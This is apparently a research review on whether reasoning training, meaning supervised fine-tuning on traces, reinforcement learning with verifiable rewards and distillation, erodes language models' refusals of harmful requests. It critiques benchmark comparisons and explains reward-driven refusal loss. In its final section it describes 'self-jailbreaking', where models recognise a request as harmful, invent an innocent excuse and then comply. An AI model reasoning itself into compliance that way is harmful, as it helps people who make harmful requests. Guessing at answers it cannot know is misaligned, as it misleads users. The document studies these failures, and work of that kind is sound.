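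The SFT pairs at least compare models with their actual starting points, but the distilled pairs don't, because none of those four models started from an instruct model. In the RL group, Kini and colleagues compared the two Qwen3 models with a sibling, Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507. They compared DeepScaleR with Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, but DeepScaleR's developers had started from DeepSeek's 1.5-billion-parameter distilled model.

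The study also includes that distilled model, so its scores can be compared with DeepScaleR's to show the effect of reinforcement learning. With neutral instructions, the toxicity score was 23.3 for the distilled model and 23.6 for DeepScaleR. Stereotyped answers rose from 39.0% to 43.0%, and refusals of harmless ethics questions fell from 49.8% to 46.4%. Reinforcement learning therefore changed the model fairly little. Kini and colleagues don't make this comparison. They compare DeepScaleR's toxicity with the instruct model's 11.9 and attribute the increase to reinforcement learning.

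DeepScaleR also accounts for nearly all of the stereotyping in the RL group. The other two models in that average gave stereotyped answers 0.0% and 0.2% of the time. The finding that reinforcement learning amplifies bias most, at least with neutral instructions, therefore depends on one very small model. Among the distilled models, too, the smallest gave stereotyped answers far more often (39.0%) than the three larger ones (between 0% and 2%).

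The instruct column can also mislead, because its toxicity scores average all five instruct models, although each route used only some of them as baselines. Compared with each model's own baseline, toxicity with neutral instructions rises by 21.7 points for RL and 18.0 for SFT. This reverses the order that Kini and colleagues report, though SFT still does worse than RL when the instructions forbid toxic text.

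The paper's headline chart shows maths scores rising and all six trustworthiness scores falling, but not for the same set of models. The maths bars average one 1.5-billion-parameter model from each training route. The toxicity, ethics, privacy and robustness scores come from the SFT models, stereotyping from the RL models and safety from the distilled models. If the chart had used the distilled models for privacy too, it would have shown a rise from 77.6 to 94.9 instead of a fall to 17.3.

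The most alarming result is the fall in safety from 80% to 20%, which applies only to distilled models tested on HADES, a set of prompts written to draw out harmful answers. Kini and colleagues give model-by-model tables for the other five dimensions but not for this one. The drop shows that DeepSeek's distillation data did not give the four distilled models refusals as strong as those of ordinary instruct models. This gap in safety coverage matters to anyone who downloads one. The drop can't show that reasoning training eroded the models' refusals, because none of them had been safety-tuned before distillation.

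Kini and colleagues also checked which trustworthiness results developers publish with their models. The table below shows their count for safety and stereotyping. They found none for the other four dimensions.

| Model report | Safety results | Stereotyping results |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 | Yes | No |
| Qwen3 | No | No |
| DeepScaleR | No | No |
| s1 and s1.1 | No | No |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill | Yes | No |
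| OpenAI o1 | Yes | Yes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Yes | Yes |
| GPT-4 and GPT-5 | Yes | Yes |

The three reports without safety results cover every model in the study's SFT and RL groups. Kini and colleagues left those groups out of their own safety test, so it doesn't supply the missing results.

Kini and colleagues suggest that the damage comes from drift, meaning that training moves a model's outputs away from those of the instruct model. They measured drift as KL divergence, the average of log(P(y|x)/Q(y|x)) over the reasoning model's responses, where P(y|x) and Q(y|x) are the probabilities that the reasoning model and the instruct model give response y to prompt x. On harmless ethics questions, the drift was 410 for the smallest SFT model, 27 for the distilled model and 19 for DeepScaleR, which fits the SFT model's poor results. But the measure adds up over every word, so long responses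 score higher even if each word differs only slightly. The researchers call their analysis diagnostic, not causal.

### Olmo 3, stage by stage

Olmo 3 looks like a better test because its developers released a checkpoint after every stage. Latif and colleagues tested twelve of the 7-billion-parameter checkpoints on 436 SORRY-Bench requests and 1,200 from AILuminate. The table shows the percentage of final answers that Claude Haiku 4.5 judged unsafe.

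| Checkpoint | SORRY-Bench | AILuminate |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 39.0 | 35.4 |
| Instruct, after SFT | 3.0 | 4.8 |
| Instruct, after preference training | 5.3 | 8.9 |
| Instruct, after RL | 3.9 | 9.8 |
| Reasoning, after SFT | 8.9 | 13.8 |
| Reasoning, after preference training | 12.2 | 18.2 |
| Reasoning, after RL | 7.6 | 15.3 |
| RL only, maths | 35.1 | 39.2 |
| RL only, code | 25.7 | 32.8 |
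| RL only, following instructions | 10.3 | 13.9 |
| RL only, general | 55.7 | 59.3 |
| RL only, mixed | 20.2 | 25.8 |

The reasoning branch was less safe at every stage and on both sets of requests. At the final stage, the gap was 3.7 points on SORRY-Bench (16 more unsafe answers out of 436) and 5.6 points on AILuminate. SORRY-Bench's own judge also rated the reasoning branch less safe, so the result doesn't depend on Claude Haiku's ratings alone.

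Latif and colleagues present the branches as two pipelines from the same base model and warn that differences in data and objectives rule out a conclusion about reasoning alone. A bigger problem is that the instruct branch's SFT began from the reasoning model's SFT checkpoint, not from the base model. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* and *Mind the (DH) Gap!* (2026), a study of how language models make risky choices, both report this.

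The actual sequence was therefore base model, reasoning SFT, then instruct SFT. On SORRY-Bench, the unsafe rate fell from 39.0% to 8.9% after reasoning SFT, whose data included safety examples. It then fell to 3.0% after instruct SFT on about 2.2 million more examples with the reasoning traces removed. The safer model had already been through reasoning SFT, so the gap between 8.9% and 3.0% shows the effect of adding instruct training to a reasoning model. It can't show how much reasoning training harms a model that was already safe, which is the question here.

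The results of the later stages also don't suggest that reasoning training caused the lower safety scores. Preference training raised the unsafe rate in both the reasoning and instruct branches. The developers had a reason to keep this stage, since *Olmo 3* reports that reinforcement learning brought larger gains after preference training than directly after SFT. Reinforcement learning then lowered the unsafe rate in three of the four comparisons, even though it had no KL penalty. The exception was the instruct model on AILuminate, where the rate rose from 8.9% to 9.8%.

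Changes of about a point mean little in these tests. Latif and colleagues ran the instruct SFT checkpoint twice with the same settings and got 3.0% and 3.9% on SORRY-Bench. The instruct model's scores after SFT and after RL also differ by 0.9 points. But on AILuminate, the rise from 4.8% to 9.8% is much larger than the 0.6-point difference between the two runs.

The five RL-only models went straight from the base model to reinforcement learning, without SFT or preference training. They had no safety tuning to lose, so they can't show whether reinforcement learning erodes it, but they do show how the rewards affect safety on their own. The effects differed widely by reward. Maths rewards had little consistent effect, with a slightly lower unsafe rate than the base model's on SORRY-Bench and a slightly higher one on AILuminate. Rewards for following instructions lowered the rate to 10.3%, and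 general rewards raised it to 55.7%.

Even that contrast depends on the judge. In a separate check, Latif and colleagues had three models score responses from the base model and two RL-only models. Claude Haiku gave unsafe rates of 50% for the base model, 46% for the maths model and 67% for the general one. A GPT model gave 33%, 41% and 31%, and Claude Opus gave 28%, 20% and 21%, so each judge rated a different model least safe. The judges' rankings agreed closely across the larger set of checkpoints, but Haiku was the strictest, often marking borderline explanations or long discussions of a harmful subject as unsafe.

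Latif and colleagues also set different output limits: 12,000 tokens (pieces of words) for reasoning models, 4,096 for RL-only models and 1,024 for Olmo 3's instruct models. The low limit favours the instruct branch because it could cut off an answer before it became harmful. Refusals are short, so the limit probably doesn't explain the whole gap. A rerun with equal limits would be easy.

### Qwen3 with thinking on and off

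Qwen3 models have a switch that turns their reasoning on or off. Latif and colleagues tested four sizes, each with the same weights and output limit in both modes. The table shows unsafe final answers across both sets of requests combined, then the share of SORRY-Bench requests that the models fulfilled, according to that benchmark's own judge.

| Model size | Unsafe, off (%) | Unsafe, on (%) | Fulfilled, off (%) | Fulfilled, on (%) |
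|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 47.1 | 52.8 | 68.8 | 82.8 |
| 1.7 billion | 31.7 | 40.8 | 50.6 | 72.8 |
| 4 billion | 16.4 | 18.9 | 31.3 | 53.2 |
| 8 billion | 18.3 | 20.0 | 37.1 | 58.6 |

Thinking made the answers less safe at every model size. For the largest model, the increase in unsafe answers was small enough to be chance when Claude Haiku was the judge (p = 0.0535). SORRY-Bench's judge found a gap of more than 20 points for the same model, so the size of the effect is quite uncertain, though its direction is less so. *SafeRBench*, which graded the risk of responses differently, had found that reasoning made mid-sized Qwen3 models safer.

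Latif and colleagues also report larger increases, of 5.2 to 13.4 points, when they count a response as unsafe if either its trace or its answer is unsafe. The answer-only rates are a fairer comparison, because responses with thinking off have no trace that could be judged unsafe.

Comparing Qwen3 with thinking on and off gives good evidence about the effect of the mode of answering. The model has had the same training in both conditions, so the extra unsafe answers must come from generating in thinking mode. But the comparison measures only the second bracket in the equation above, because Qwen3 has been through reasoning training even when thinking is off. If that training had raised the unsafe rate from 10% to 30% in both modes, the comparison would show no difference between them.

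People could also make the opposite mistake and blame reasoning training for a gap in safety coverage. If a developer puts most of its refusal examples into the data for direct answers, thinking mode will look less safe even if learning to reason did no damage. In that case, adding more refusals with reasoning traces might close the gap.

Another pair in the study comes closer to a before-and-after test, because Latif and colleagues describe Qwen2.5-3B as the model from which VibeThinker-3B was trained. They collected eight responses from each model to each of 200 harmful requests, and found that 12.3% of Qwen's answers and 16.6% of VibeThinker's were unsafe. They include Qwen only as a reference and report no significance test for the gap. Their repair method, ESPG, tries small random changes to the weights and moves toward those that a safety judge scores higher. It cut the unsafe rate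 of VibeThinker's full outputs from 15.4% to 9.9%.

The choice of prompts can change which of these two models looks safer. When Latif and colleagues reworded the SORRY-Bench requests in 20 styles, Qwen2.5-3B's highest fulfilment rate for any style was 94.3%, while VibeThinker's was 58.8%. VibeThinker's unfinished responses may explain part of that difference, but plainly worded requests alone would not have revealed it.

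Models that can reason don't always have a high unsafe rate. In the same study, Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Sonnet 5, which could reason before answering, gave unsafe answers to between 3.2% and 5.5% of the requests. Both are much larger commercial systems with their own safety training, so their results do little to explain why small open models do worse.

### What would settle the question

*Mitigating Reasoning-Induced Misalignment via Safety-Direction Penalty* (2026) has much of the design needed to answer this question. It starts from safety-tuned Qwen2.5 instruct models and fine-tunes them on about 10,000 harmless reasoning examples. A keyword search flagged only 146 of the examples, nearly all because a chemistry or science question mentioned the poison ricin, so harmful training data is an unlikely explanation for any loss of safety. The control is the weak point because it uses a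 different collection of text and different markers around the reasoning. The paper acknowledges that the comparison can't separate the effects of response length or mathematical content from those of reasoning itself.

A decisive experiment would take one safety-tuned instruct model and compare five versions of it:

- the original, with no further training;
- a copy fine-tuned on questions with full reasoning traces;
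- a copy fine-tuned on the same questions with short answers;
- a copy fine-tuned on the same questions with long explanations that don't reason toward an answer;
- a copy trained on the same questions by RLVR.

None of the added data would contain harmful requests or refusals. The researchers would match the amount of training as closely as possible and repeat each run several times, because a single run can turn out badly by chance. They would also check that the reasoning copies had improved at maths, which the smallest SFT model in Kini and colleagues' study had not.

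Every reasoning copy would then answer with reasoning on and off, under the same output limit as the other copies. At least two judges would score the answers and traces separately, without knowing which copy wrote them, and people would check a sample. The test would need plain requests, reworded ones, and harmless ones to measure over-refusal.

It would also need many requests. With 436 requests, the 3.7-point gap between the final Olmo 3 checkpoints had a 95% confidence interval of 1.2 to 6.2 points. Even about 1,600 requests did not clearly establish the 1.7-point effect of thinking in the largest Qwen3 model. Sampling several responses to each request reduces the noise but can't make up for a narrow set of requests.

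If the copy trained on reasoning traces became less safe than the copies trained on short answers and long explanations, even with its reasoning off, that would be good evidence that learning to reason from traces erodes refusals. If it were less safe only with its reasoning on, the problem would be how the model uses its trace, and training on safety examples with traces would be the obvious thing to try. If all the fine-tuned copies became less safe by the same amount, the result would be another case of ordinary fine-tuning eroding safety, and would have little to do with reasoning.

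## Does reinforcement learning weaken refusals less than copying reasoning traces?

Reinforcement learning probably weakens refusals less than copying reasoning traces does, although few studies have tested refusals directly. In the closest comparison, two models that copied reasoning traces became much less safe, while six models trained by reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) changed little on average. That average understates the harm from RLVR because it includes models with hardly any safety tuning to lose. The instruct models in the study became slightly less safe. RLVR also makes models answer unanswerable questions that they should decline, and it may be no better than copying traces in this respect.

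### Why rewards for correct answers might leave refusals alone

Rewarding a model for correct maths answers might leave its refusals unchanged, because the correctness of an answer has no obvious connection with whether the model refuses to help with fraud. Cho, Song and colleagues (2025) turn this idea into a theorem about RLVR with a KL penalty in *Breaking the Safety-Capability Tradeoff*.

They sort the responses a model could give to a prompt into a limited number of paths, such as declining or working through the request. Each path *r* has a fixed chance g(r) of earning the reward and a fixed chance s(r) of being safe. The reference model, normally the model before this training, takes path *r* with probability p(r). Training looks for the new probabilities q(r) that maximise

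Σ q(r) g(r) − β Σ q(r) log(q(r) / p(r)).

The first sum is the expected reward and the second is the KL penalty. The best solution multiplies each old probability by a weight, then rescales the results so that they add up to 1:

q(r) = p(r) w(r) / E[w], where w(r) = exp(g(r)/β).

E[w] is the average weight under the reference model. Paths that earn more reward get larger weights, and a smaller β exaggerates the difference.

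The model's average safety was E[s] before training and is E[s·w] / E[w] afterward. By the definition of covariance, E[s·w] = E[s]·E[w] + Cov(s, w). Dividing by E[w] and subtracting the old safety gives

change in safety = Cov(s, w) / E[w].

Safety therefore falls if the safer paths tend to earn less reward, rises if they tend to earn more, and stays the same if safety and reward are unrelated. Cho and colleagues state the theorem as an upper limit on the size of the change, but their proof gives this exact equality.

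Suppose the model receives the earlier request for a fraudulent letter that must contain the word "urgent" three times. It refuses with probability 0.8 and writes the letter with probability 0.2. The instruction checker scores the safe refusal 0 and the unsafe letter 1.

With β = 1, the refusal has a weight of exp(0) = 1 and the letter has a weight of exp(1) ≈ 2.72. The average weight is 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 2.72 ≈ 1.34, so the probability of refusing falls from 0.80 to 0.8 / 1.34 ≈ 0.60. The covariance formula gives the same change, −0.27 / 1.34 ≈ −0.20. With β = 0.5, the letter's weight rises to 7.39 and the probability of refusing falls to about 0.35.

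If both responses earn the same reward, the weights are equal and the probability of refusing stays at 0.80. Cho and colleagues have this case in mind for maths, where a letter and a refusal would both earn zero reward. If a developer rewarded the refusal instead of the letter, the probability of refusing would rise to about 0.92 with β = 1.

### Where the theorem falls short

The theorem assumes that training can change the answer to one prompt without affecting the answers to others. A real model uses the same weights for every prompt, so maths training can also change how it responds to harmful requests.

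If each prompt were separate, SFT on maths traces could not affect responses to harmful requests either. But Qi and colleagues and Cao and colleagues both found that SFT on harmless data can weaken refusals, and the SFT models that Cho and colleagues tested became much less safe. The theorem therefore can't explain why RLVR would do less damage than SFT.

It also relies on safety and reward being independent, which Cho and colleagues assume but don't measure. They suggest that a well-designed reward can make them independent by giving zero outside the target task. A maths checker does roughly that, but an instruction checker can reward compliance with a harmful request, as in the example.

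When independence fails, the paper offers a fallback limit. The change in safety can be no larger than the square root of the χ² divergence, which measures how far the new probabilities have moved from the old ones. In the letter example with β = 1, this limit is 0.51 and the actual change is 0.20. With β = 0.5, the limit is 1.12, which rules out nothing because safety ranges only from 0 to 1.

The KL penalties in the experiments were also far weaker than in the example. Cho and colleagues set β to 0.0001 for their 7-billion-parameter models and 0.001 for the 32-billion-parameter one. With β = 0.001, the letter's weight would be exp(1000), and the best solution would almost never refuse. A penalty that weak gives refusals no real protection, so if they survive, it must be because the rewards have little to do with them or because training stops long before reaching the best solution.

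### What happened to the models

Cho and colleagues compared six RLVR models and two SFT models with the models they started from. They used 1,418 harmful prompts from five sets, and the HarmBench classifier judged the responses. In the pooled comparisons, the unsafe rate fell by 3.2 points after RLVR (95% confidence interval 2.3 to 4.1) and rose by 24.8 points after SFT (22.7 to 26.7).

The individual results are less favourable to RLVR. The table combines the five sets, weighted by their number of prompts.

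| Starting model | Further training | Unsafe before (%) | Unsafe after (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | RLVR on maths | 26.0 | 28.6 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | RLVR on maths, with GRPO | 59.8 | 51.0 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | RLVR on maths, with REINFORCE++ | 59.8 | 39.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | RLVR on code | 14.5 | 15.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | RLVR on maths | 14.5 | 16.9 |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | RLVR on maths | 9.8 | 13.8 |
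| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | SFT on traces (OpenThinker) | 9.8 | 25.0 |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | SFT on traces (s1.1) | 9.8 | 44.1 |

The pooled fall in the unsafe rate comes entirely from the two models that started from Qwen2.5-Math-7B. That model had extra training on mathematical text but no instruction or safety tuning, and it gave unsafe answers to more than half the prompts. In the other four RLVR comparisons, the unsafe rate rose by an average of 2.4 points. REINFORCE++, the other reinforcement learning method in the table, produced the largest fall, but Cho and colleagues tested it on harmful prompts only with Qwen2.5-Math-7B.

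The three instruct models are the relevant ones for judging whether training weakens refusals. The code model's rise is small enough to be chance. A second judge, which scores harmfulness from 0 to 4, rated the model slightly safer than its starting model on all five sets.

The evidence is clearer for the 32-billion-parameter model, where RLVR seems to have weakened refusals somewhat, but only on some kinds of request. On the largest set, 1,000 prompts from BeaverTails, the model's rate of unsafe answers rose from 9.9% to 15.7%, an increase of 58 answers. The standard errors are only about one percentage point, so the rise is unlikely to be chance, and the second judge also scored those answers as more harmful. On the other 418 prompts, the number of unsafe answers went from about 40 to 39.

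SFT damaged the safety of the same starting model much more than RLVR did. The unsafe rate on BeaverTails was 27.5% for OpenThinker and 50.3% for s1.1, both trained with SFT. That gap is larger than the one between OpenThinker and the RLVR model, so which traces a developer uses and how they train on them may matter as much as the choice between SFT and RLVR.

The comparison is also unequal because the RLVR model improved so little at maths. Its MATH500 score rose from 81.6% to 82.2%, while the SFT models OpenThinker and s1.1 reached 93.2% and 91.6%. On AIME 2024, a harder maths competition, the RLVR model improved from 13.3% to 16.7%, while the SFT models reached 60.0% and 53.3%. The 7-billion-parameter instruct model did slightly worse on two of the three maths tests after RLVR. Training that has so little effect on maths ability might also have little effect on refusals.

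RLVR did bring large gains in some of the other models. Qwen2.5-7B went from 64.6% to 78.2% on MATH500, while its unsafe rate rose by only 2.6 points. But that was a base model, so the result doesn't establish whether an instruct model would have lost more of its refusals with the same gains. The comparison still lacks an instruct model that learns as much from RLVR as OpenThinker learned from traces.

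The prompt format also adds some uncertainty. Cho and colleagues gave every model plain labels for the user and the assistant, followed by an instruction to think step by step. They left out the special markers that normally surround a conversation in an instruct model's input. They had used the same format to train their own RLVR models. Results from this format may not show how well any of these models refuse in ordinary chat. The 32-billion-parameter RLVR model's harmfulness scores changed when the researchers removed the step-by-step instruction.

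The toxicity results from Kini and colleagues don't settle the matter either, because which method looks worse depends on the baseline.

### Why copying tends to cause more forgetting

Researchers have compared the two methods more carefully on abilities other than refusing. When a model learns a new task, it often gets worse at things it could already do, a problem called catastrophic forgetting. A model could lose its tendency to refuse in the same way.

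Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, trained a small Qwen instruct model on maths, science questions or tool use, using either SFT or GRPO without a KL penalty. They trained dozens of versions with different settings so they could compare models that had learned the new task equally well. The RL models scored almost as well as before on six older benchmarks, while the SFT models scored much lower, especially after maths training. This comparison avoids the unequal learning in Cho and colleagues' data, but none of the six benchmarks tests whether a model refuses harmful requests.

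In *Retaining by Doing*, Chen, Razin and colleagues (2025) trained four Llama and Qwen instruct models on instruction following, general knowledge or Countdown, an arithmetic puzzle in which the model has to combine given numbers to reach a target. They then tested each model on five other tasks, two of which were safety datasets.

Training Llama 3.1 8B Instruct on the Countdown puzzle with SFT lowered its average score on the other tasks by 36.4 points. Training it with GRPO raised that average by 0.5 points, even though its Countdown score improved by 60.4 points, compared with 25.5 for SFT. For Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the average on the other tasks fell by 29.2 points after SFT and rose by 0.3 after GRPO, which again taught the puzzle better. So less learning can't explain why RL caused less forgetting here. But the averages combine safety with general abilities, so gains elsewhere could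 hide a small loss of refusals. The SFT examples were also correct answers from a larger Llama model, not the long traces that developers use to teach reasoning.

Both groups of researchers attribute the difference to on-policy data, meaning responses the model being trained has just written. RL strengthens responses the model already gives at least occasionally. SFT can pull the model toward text it would almost never have written, and that larger shift may disturb more of its existing behaviour.

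The experiments support this explanation over two others: that RL forgets less because it also learns from wrong answers, which SFT normally leaves out, and that it forgets less mainly because of the KL penalty. Shenfeld and colleagues found that a version of RL trained only on its correct answers forgot about as little as GRPO, while a method that learned from right and wrong answers written by other models behaved more like SFT. Chen and colleagues removed the KL penalty and found a similar balance of learning and forgetting, except when they trained the Llama models on instruction following.

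The two groups disagree about how well forgetting can be predicted from KL divergence, a measure of how far training has moved a model's responses on the new task from those of the original model. Shenfeld and colleagues found that it explained 96% of the variation in forgetting in a small image-recognition experiment and 71% in language models. Chen and colleagues found only a moderate correlation of 0.52. In one of their comparisons, a Llama model trained to copy its own earlier answers moved less than one trained to copy a larger model's answers (39.3 against 48.4) but forgot more (34.6 points against 28.9). A small KL divergence is therefore not good evidence that refusals have survived, so developers still need to test them.

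Shenfeld and colleagues also prove, under simplifying assumptions, that RL without a KL penalty ends at the model closest to the original of all those that earn the full reward. That model may still be far from the original. In the letter example, only writing the letter earns the reward, so every model that earns the full reward writes it every time. When β approaches zero, Cho and colleagues' formula gives the same result. RL avoids changes that the reward doesn't require, but if the reward favours complying, it has to remove the refusal.

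Copying is not always harmful. When Shenfeld and colleagues fine-tuned a model on the outputs of an RL-trained one, it forgot no more than the RL-trained model had. In the image experiment, SFT caused even less forgetting than RL when the researchers chose the correct labels that required the smallest change. Chen and colleagues found that SFT caused little forgetting when the model wrote new answers before each pass through the training questions, but not when it wrote them only once, at the start.

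*Learning Style, Forgetting Semantics* (2026) offers another reason why correct examples can do damage. In the simple classification model it analyses, SFT learns the style of the examples as well as their meaning, and fitting the style can disrupt earlier correct predictions. Real language models are much more complicated, but reasoning traces do have a strong style of their own.

How much fine-tuning reduces safety depends on what the model copies. Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT*, fine-tuned models on 20,480 maths questions, either with full reasoning traces or with only the worked solutions. Safety fell much more with the traces. The questions and solutions were the same, so mathematical content alone can't explain the difference. This comparison nearly isolates the effect of reasoning from that of ordinary fine-tuning, but it started from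 base models, which had no trained refusals to weaken.

### When reinforcement learning forgets too

RL does not always forget less than SFT. Chen and colleagues simulated learning with simple probability curves, where one peak represented old knowledge and another the new task. RL kept the old peak nearly intact while moving the other to its target, but it began to forget when the target was far from where the model started. When the model had only one peak, RL forgot slightly more than SFT. RL could similarly weaken refusals if a new skill requires behaviour very different from the model's existing behaviour, although the simulation did not involve language.

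Evidence from released models is also less favourable to RL than the controlled experiments are. *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale* (Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues, 2026) compared nearly 30 models with the versions they came from, and grouped RL and SFT reasoning models together because the two had forgotten similar amounts. The comparison can't isolate the effect of the training method because the models also differed in their data and amount of training, and it measured knowledge and reasoning rather than refusals. But it is closer than the controlled experiments to how developers train models.

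Some of the difference may depend on when RL takes place. *SFT-as-Context Mitigates Forgetting in Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports that further RL on DeepSeek's distilled Qwen models caused almost no loss of instruction following. Those models had already gone through SFT on 800,000 examples, and the small loss during RL doesn't measure how much instruction following they lost in that earlier stage.

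During RL, a model can even lose skills that the training is supposed to teach. *Endogenous Forgetting in RL Post-Training* (Shen, Milani and colleagues, 2026) explains how this happens with GRPO. Once all of the model's responses to a question are correct, their advantages are all zero and the question no longer contributes to training. Updates for other questions can then undo what the model learned.

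To test whether this shifting focus matters, Shen and colleagues collected successful answers from RL runs and used them for SFT on fresh copies of the starting models. They trained some copies on the answers in their original order and others on the same answers shuffled. In one coding experiment, a Llama model trained in the original order finished 12.4 points below the best results it had reached on individual questions, compared with 4.3 points for the model trained in shuffled order. The answers were identical, so the order must have caused the extra forgetting.

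Mixing earlier successes back into training reduced the forgetting, both in this experiment and in RL. A maths question that the model has mastered may start contributing to training again if the model begins to get it wrong, but maths-only RLVR doesn't correct weakened refusals this way because it never includes harmful requests.

### Answering questions that have no answer

RLVR does badly weaken one kind of refusal, the "I don't know" that a model should give when a question lacks the information needed to answer it. In *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, Shi, Zhao and Song (2025) trained four models on about 40,000 competition maths problems, then gave them unanswerable questions with instructions to reply "I don't know" if they didn't know the answer.

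After the training, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct declined to answer 8% of a set of unanswerable maths problems, down from 30%. The rate fell for all four models, and Llama 3.1 8B Instruct ended up declining almost none.

This happens because the reward was 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with a 5% chance of being right therefore earns 0.05 on average, while saying "I don't know" always earns 0. In Cho and colleagues' formula, declining and reward have a negative covariance, so training makes the model decline less.

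This is also evidence against treating each prompt separately. The ordinary training run contained no deliberately unanswerable questions, yet the models became less willing to decline them. This was true of factual questions, such as where all aliens are located, as well as maths. The habit of answering carried over to new prompts, perhaps partly because the instruction about not knowing appeared with every question in both training and the tests.

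Shi and colleagues did not test harmful requests, and a model could become overconfident about maths while still refusing to help with fraud. But the result shows that RLVR can remove a type of refusal even when the reward has no term for refusing, because only answering can earn reward.

SFT on reasoning traces may have much the same effect as RL. *The Hidden Costs and Measurement Gaps of Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Tu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) counts the factual questions that three models left unanswered. Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct left 2,492 unanswered, DeepSeek's distilled model of the same size left 76, and an RL-trained model left 63. On the questions that all three attempted, accuracy was almost the same, between 17.1% and 17.5%, so greater knowledge doesn't explain why the two reasoning models answered more.

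The comparison has two weaknesses. The distilled model did not start from the instruct model, so the fall from 2,492 to 76 is not a true before-and-after result. The count also includes all responses from which the researchers couldn't extract an answer, some of which may not be honest admissions of ignorance. Still, the comparison provides no evidence that RL preserves this kind of refusal better than copying traces does.

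The loss is fairly easy to prevent during RL. Shi and colleagues replaced 10% of the training problems with unanswerable versions and rewarded the model for answering "I don't know" to them. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct then declined 85% of the unanswerable maths problems instead of 8%. On unanswerable factual questions, which were absent from the training, the rate rose from 9% to 99%.

On ordinary problems, the same model's accuracy fell from 90% to 85% for grade-school maths and from 57% to 50% for a small set of competition problems, but stayed at 72% on MATH500. Faulty training examples may account for part of the drop. OpenAI's o3-mini wrote the unanswerable versions, and two of the researchers found that only about 87% of a sample were valid. The training may therefore have taught the model to decline some questions it could have solved.

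The right amount of this data also varied. With the 10% mix, a 1.5-billion-parameter maths model still declined only 4% of the unanswerable maths problems. It declined most unanswerable questions only once they made up 30% of its training.

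## Why does a model that recognises a harmful request still comply?

Recognising harm and refusing to help are partly separate processes in a language model, and training on harmless reasoning data seems to disrupt refusal far more than recognition. Several research groups have found reasoning models that identify a request as harmful, sometimes explicitly in the reasoning trace, and then answer it anyway. Their explanations differ. The model may have lost the ability to turn recognition into refusal, something may suppress the refusal just before the answer, or training may have taught the model to complete any task it is given. The evidence so far rules out only the simplest explanation, that the model can no longer recognise harmful requests.

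### Models that reason themselves into complying

*Self-Jailbreaking* (Yong and Bach, 2025) describes reasoning models that invent an innocent reason for a harmful request. In one example, a user asks, without giving any context, for a strategy for stealing customers' credit card details from a shop. The model supposes in its trace that a security professional wants to test the shop's defences, and then it answers. Yong and Bach call this self-jailbreaking because the model, not the user, supplies the excuse.

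Nine reasoning models, with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters, were tested on the 313 harmful prompts in StrongREJECT. GPT-5 scored each final answer from 1 to 5, and any score above 1 counted as unsafe. The starting models gave unsafe answers to fewer than 5% of the prompts. After harmless training on maths, science or code, the rates were between 60% and 95%.

The threshold was strict, since a score of 2 covers a mostly unhelpful answer with one useful detail. The unsafe rates apply to short traces, because the researchers fixed the reasoning at 500 tokens, although they allowed up to 8,000 in their maths and science tests. A longer trace would give a model more chances to change course, but also to generate a justification for complying.

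Only some of the nine models allow a true before-and-after comparison. The three s1.1 models do, because they are Qwen2.5 instruct models fine-tuned on 1,000 reasoning examples, but DeepSeek's distilled models don't. Yong and Bach count two models as trained by reinforcement learning alone, but one of them, Nvidia's Nemotron, was built from a DeepSeek distilled model. So only one model provides evidence that reinforcement learning can cause self-jailbreaking in a model that hasn't been trained to copy reasoning traces.

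Invented excuses also explain only part of the problem. GPT-5 found them in the traces behind 20% to 60% of the unsafe answers, depending on the model. *Reasoning Structure Matters for Safety Alignment of Reasoning Models* (Kim et al., 2026) gives an example of an unsafe answer without such an excuse. Kim et al. told a small s1 model to consider first whether a request was harmful, then asked it for a sexist email about a colleague. The model wrote that this would be unethical and illegal, and then wrote the email because the user had requested it.

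When Yong and Bach asked the reasoning models directly whether the StrongREJECT prompts were safe, the models labelled 95% to 99% of them unsafe. This is a weak test by itself, because every prompt was harmful and a model that called everything unsafe would have scored 100%. A study by In and colleagues used a measure that also penalises false alarms. Seven reasoning models and six instruct models all separated harmful from harmless requests almost perfectly, but only the reasoning models often gave harmful answers.

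The models probably didn't copy their excuses from the reasoning data. Yong and Bach searched s1.1's training examples for phrases common in those excuses, such as "maybe the user" and "hypothetical", and found none.

### How researchers measure compliance and perceived harm

As a language model processes each token, every layer produces a list of numbers called a hidden state. In Qwen2.5-7B, the list has 3,584 numbers. Researchers can treat the list as a point in a space with that many dimensions, and some kinds of behaviour correspond roughly to a direction in that space.

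To find a direction for compliance, researchers collect responses in which the model complies and responses in which it refuses. They average the hidden states in each group and subtract:

v = mean(h when complying) − mean(h when refusing).

They can then project any new hidden state *h* onto the direction:

score = (h · v) / ‖v‖.

Here h · v is the sum of the products of matching numbers in the two lists, and ‖v‖ is the length of v. Suppose hidden states had only two numbers, with an average of (3, 1) for complying and (1, 2) for refusing. The direction from refusing to complying is (2, −1), with a length of about 2.24. The complying average scores 2.24 and the refusing average scores 0. A new state of (2, 1) scores 1.34, slightly closer to complying.

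Yong and Bach found directions for compliance and perceived harm in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, using 100 questions from XSTest and five pairs of opposite instructions. For compliance, one instruction in each pair told the model to help and the other told it to refuse. For perceived harm, the instructions controlled whether the model labelled a question safe or unsafe. They kept only the responses that followed the instructions. They then measured both directions in s1.1-7B, the reasoning model trained from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct.

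Calling the direction "perceived harm" is partly an interpretation. The direction separates cases where the model followed an instruction to answer "unsafe" from cases where it followed the opposite instruction, so it may not measure the model's own judgement.

At the end of the prompt, before any reasoning, the original Qwen model had a strongly negative compliance score, while the reasoning model, s1.1-7B, had a strongly positive one. The reasoning model was therefore already leaning toward answering before it wrote any justification for doing so.

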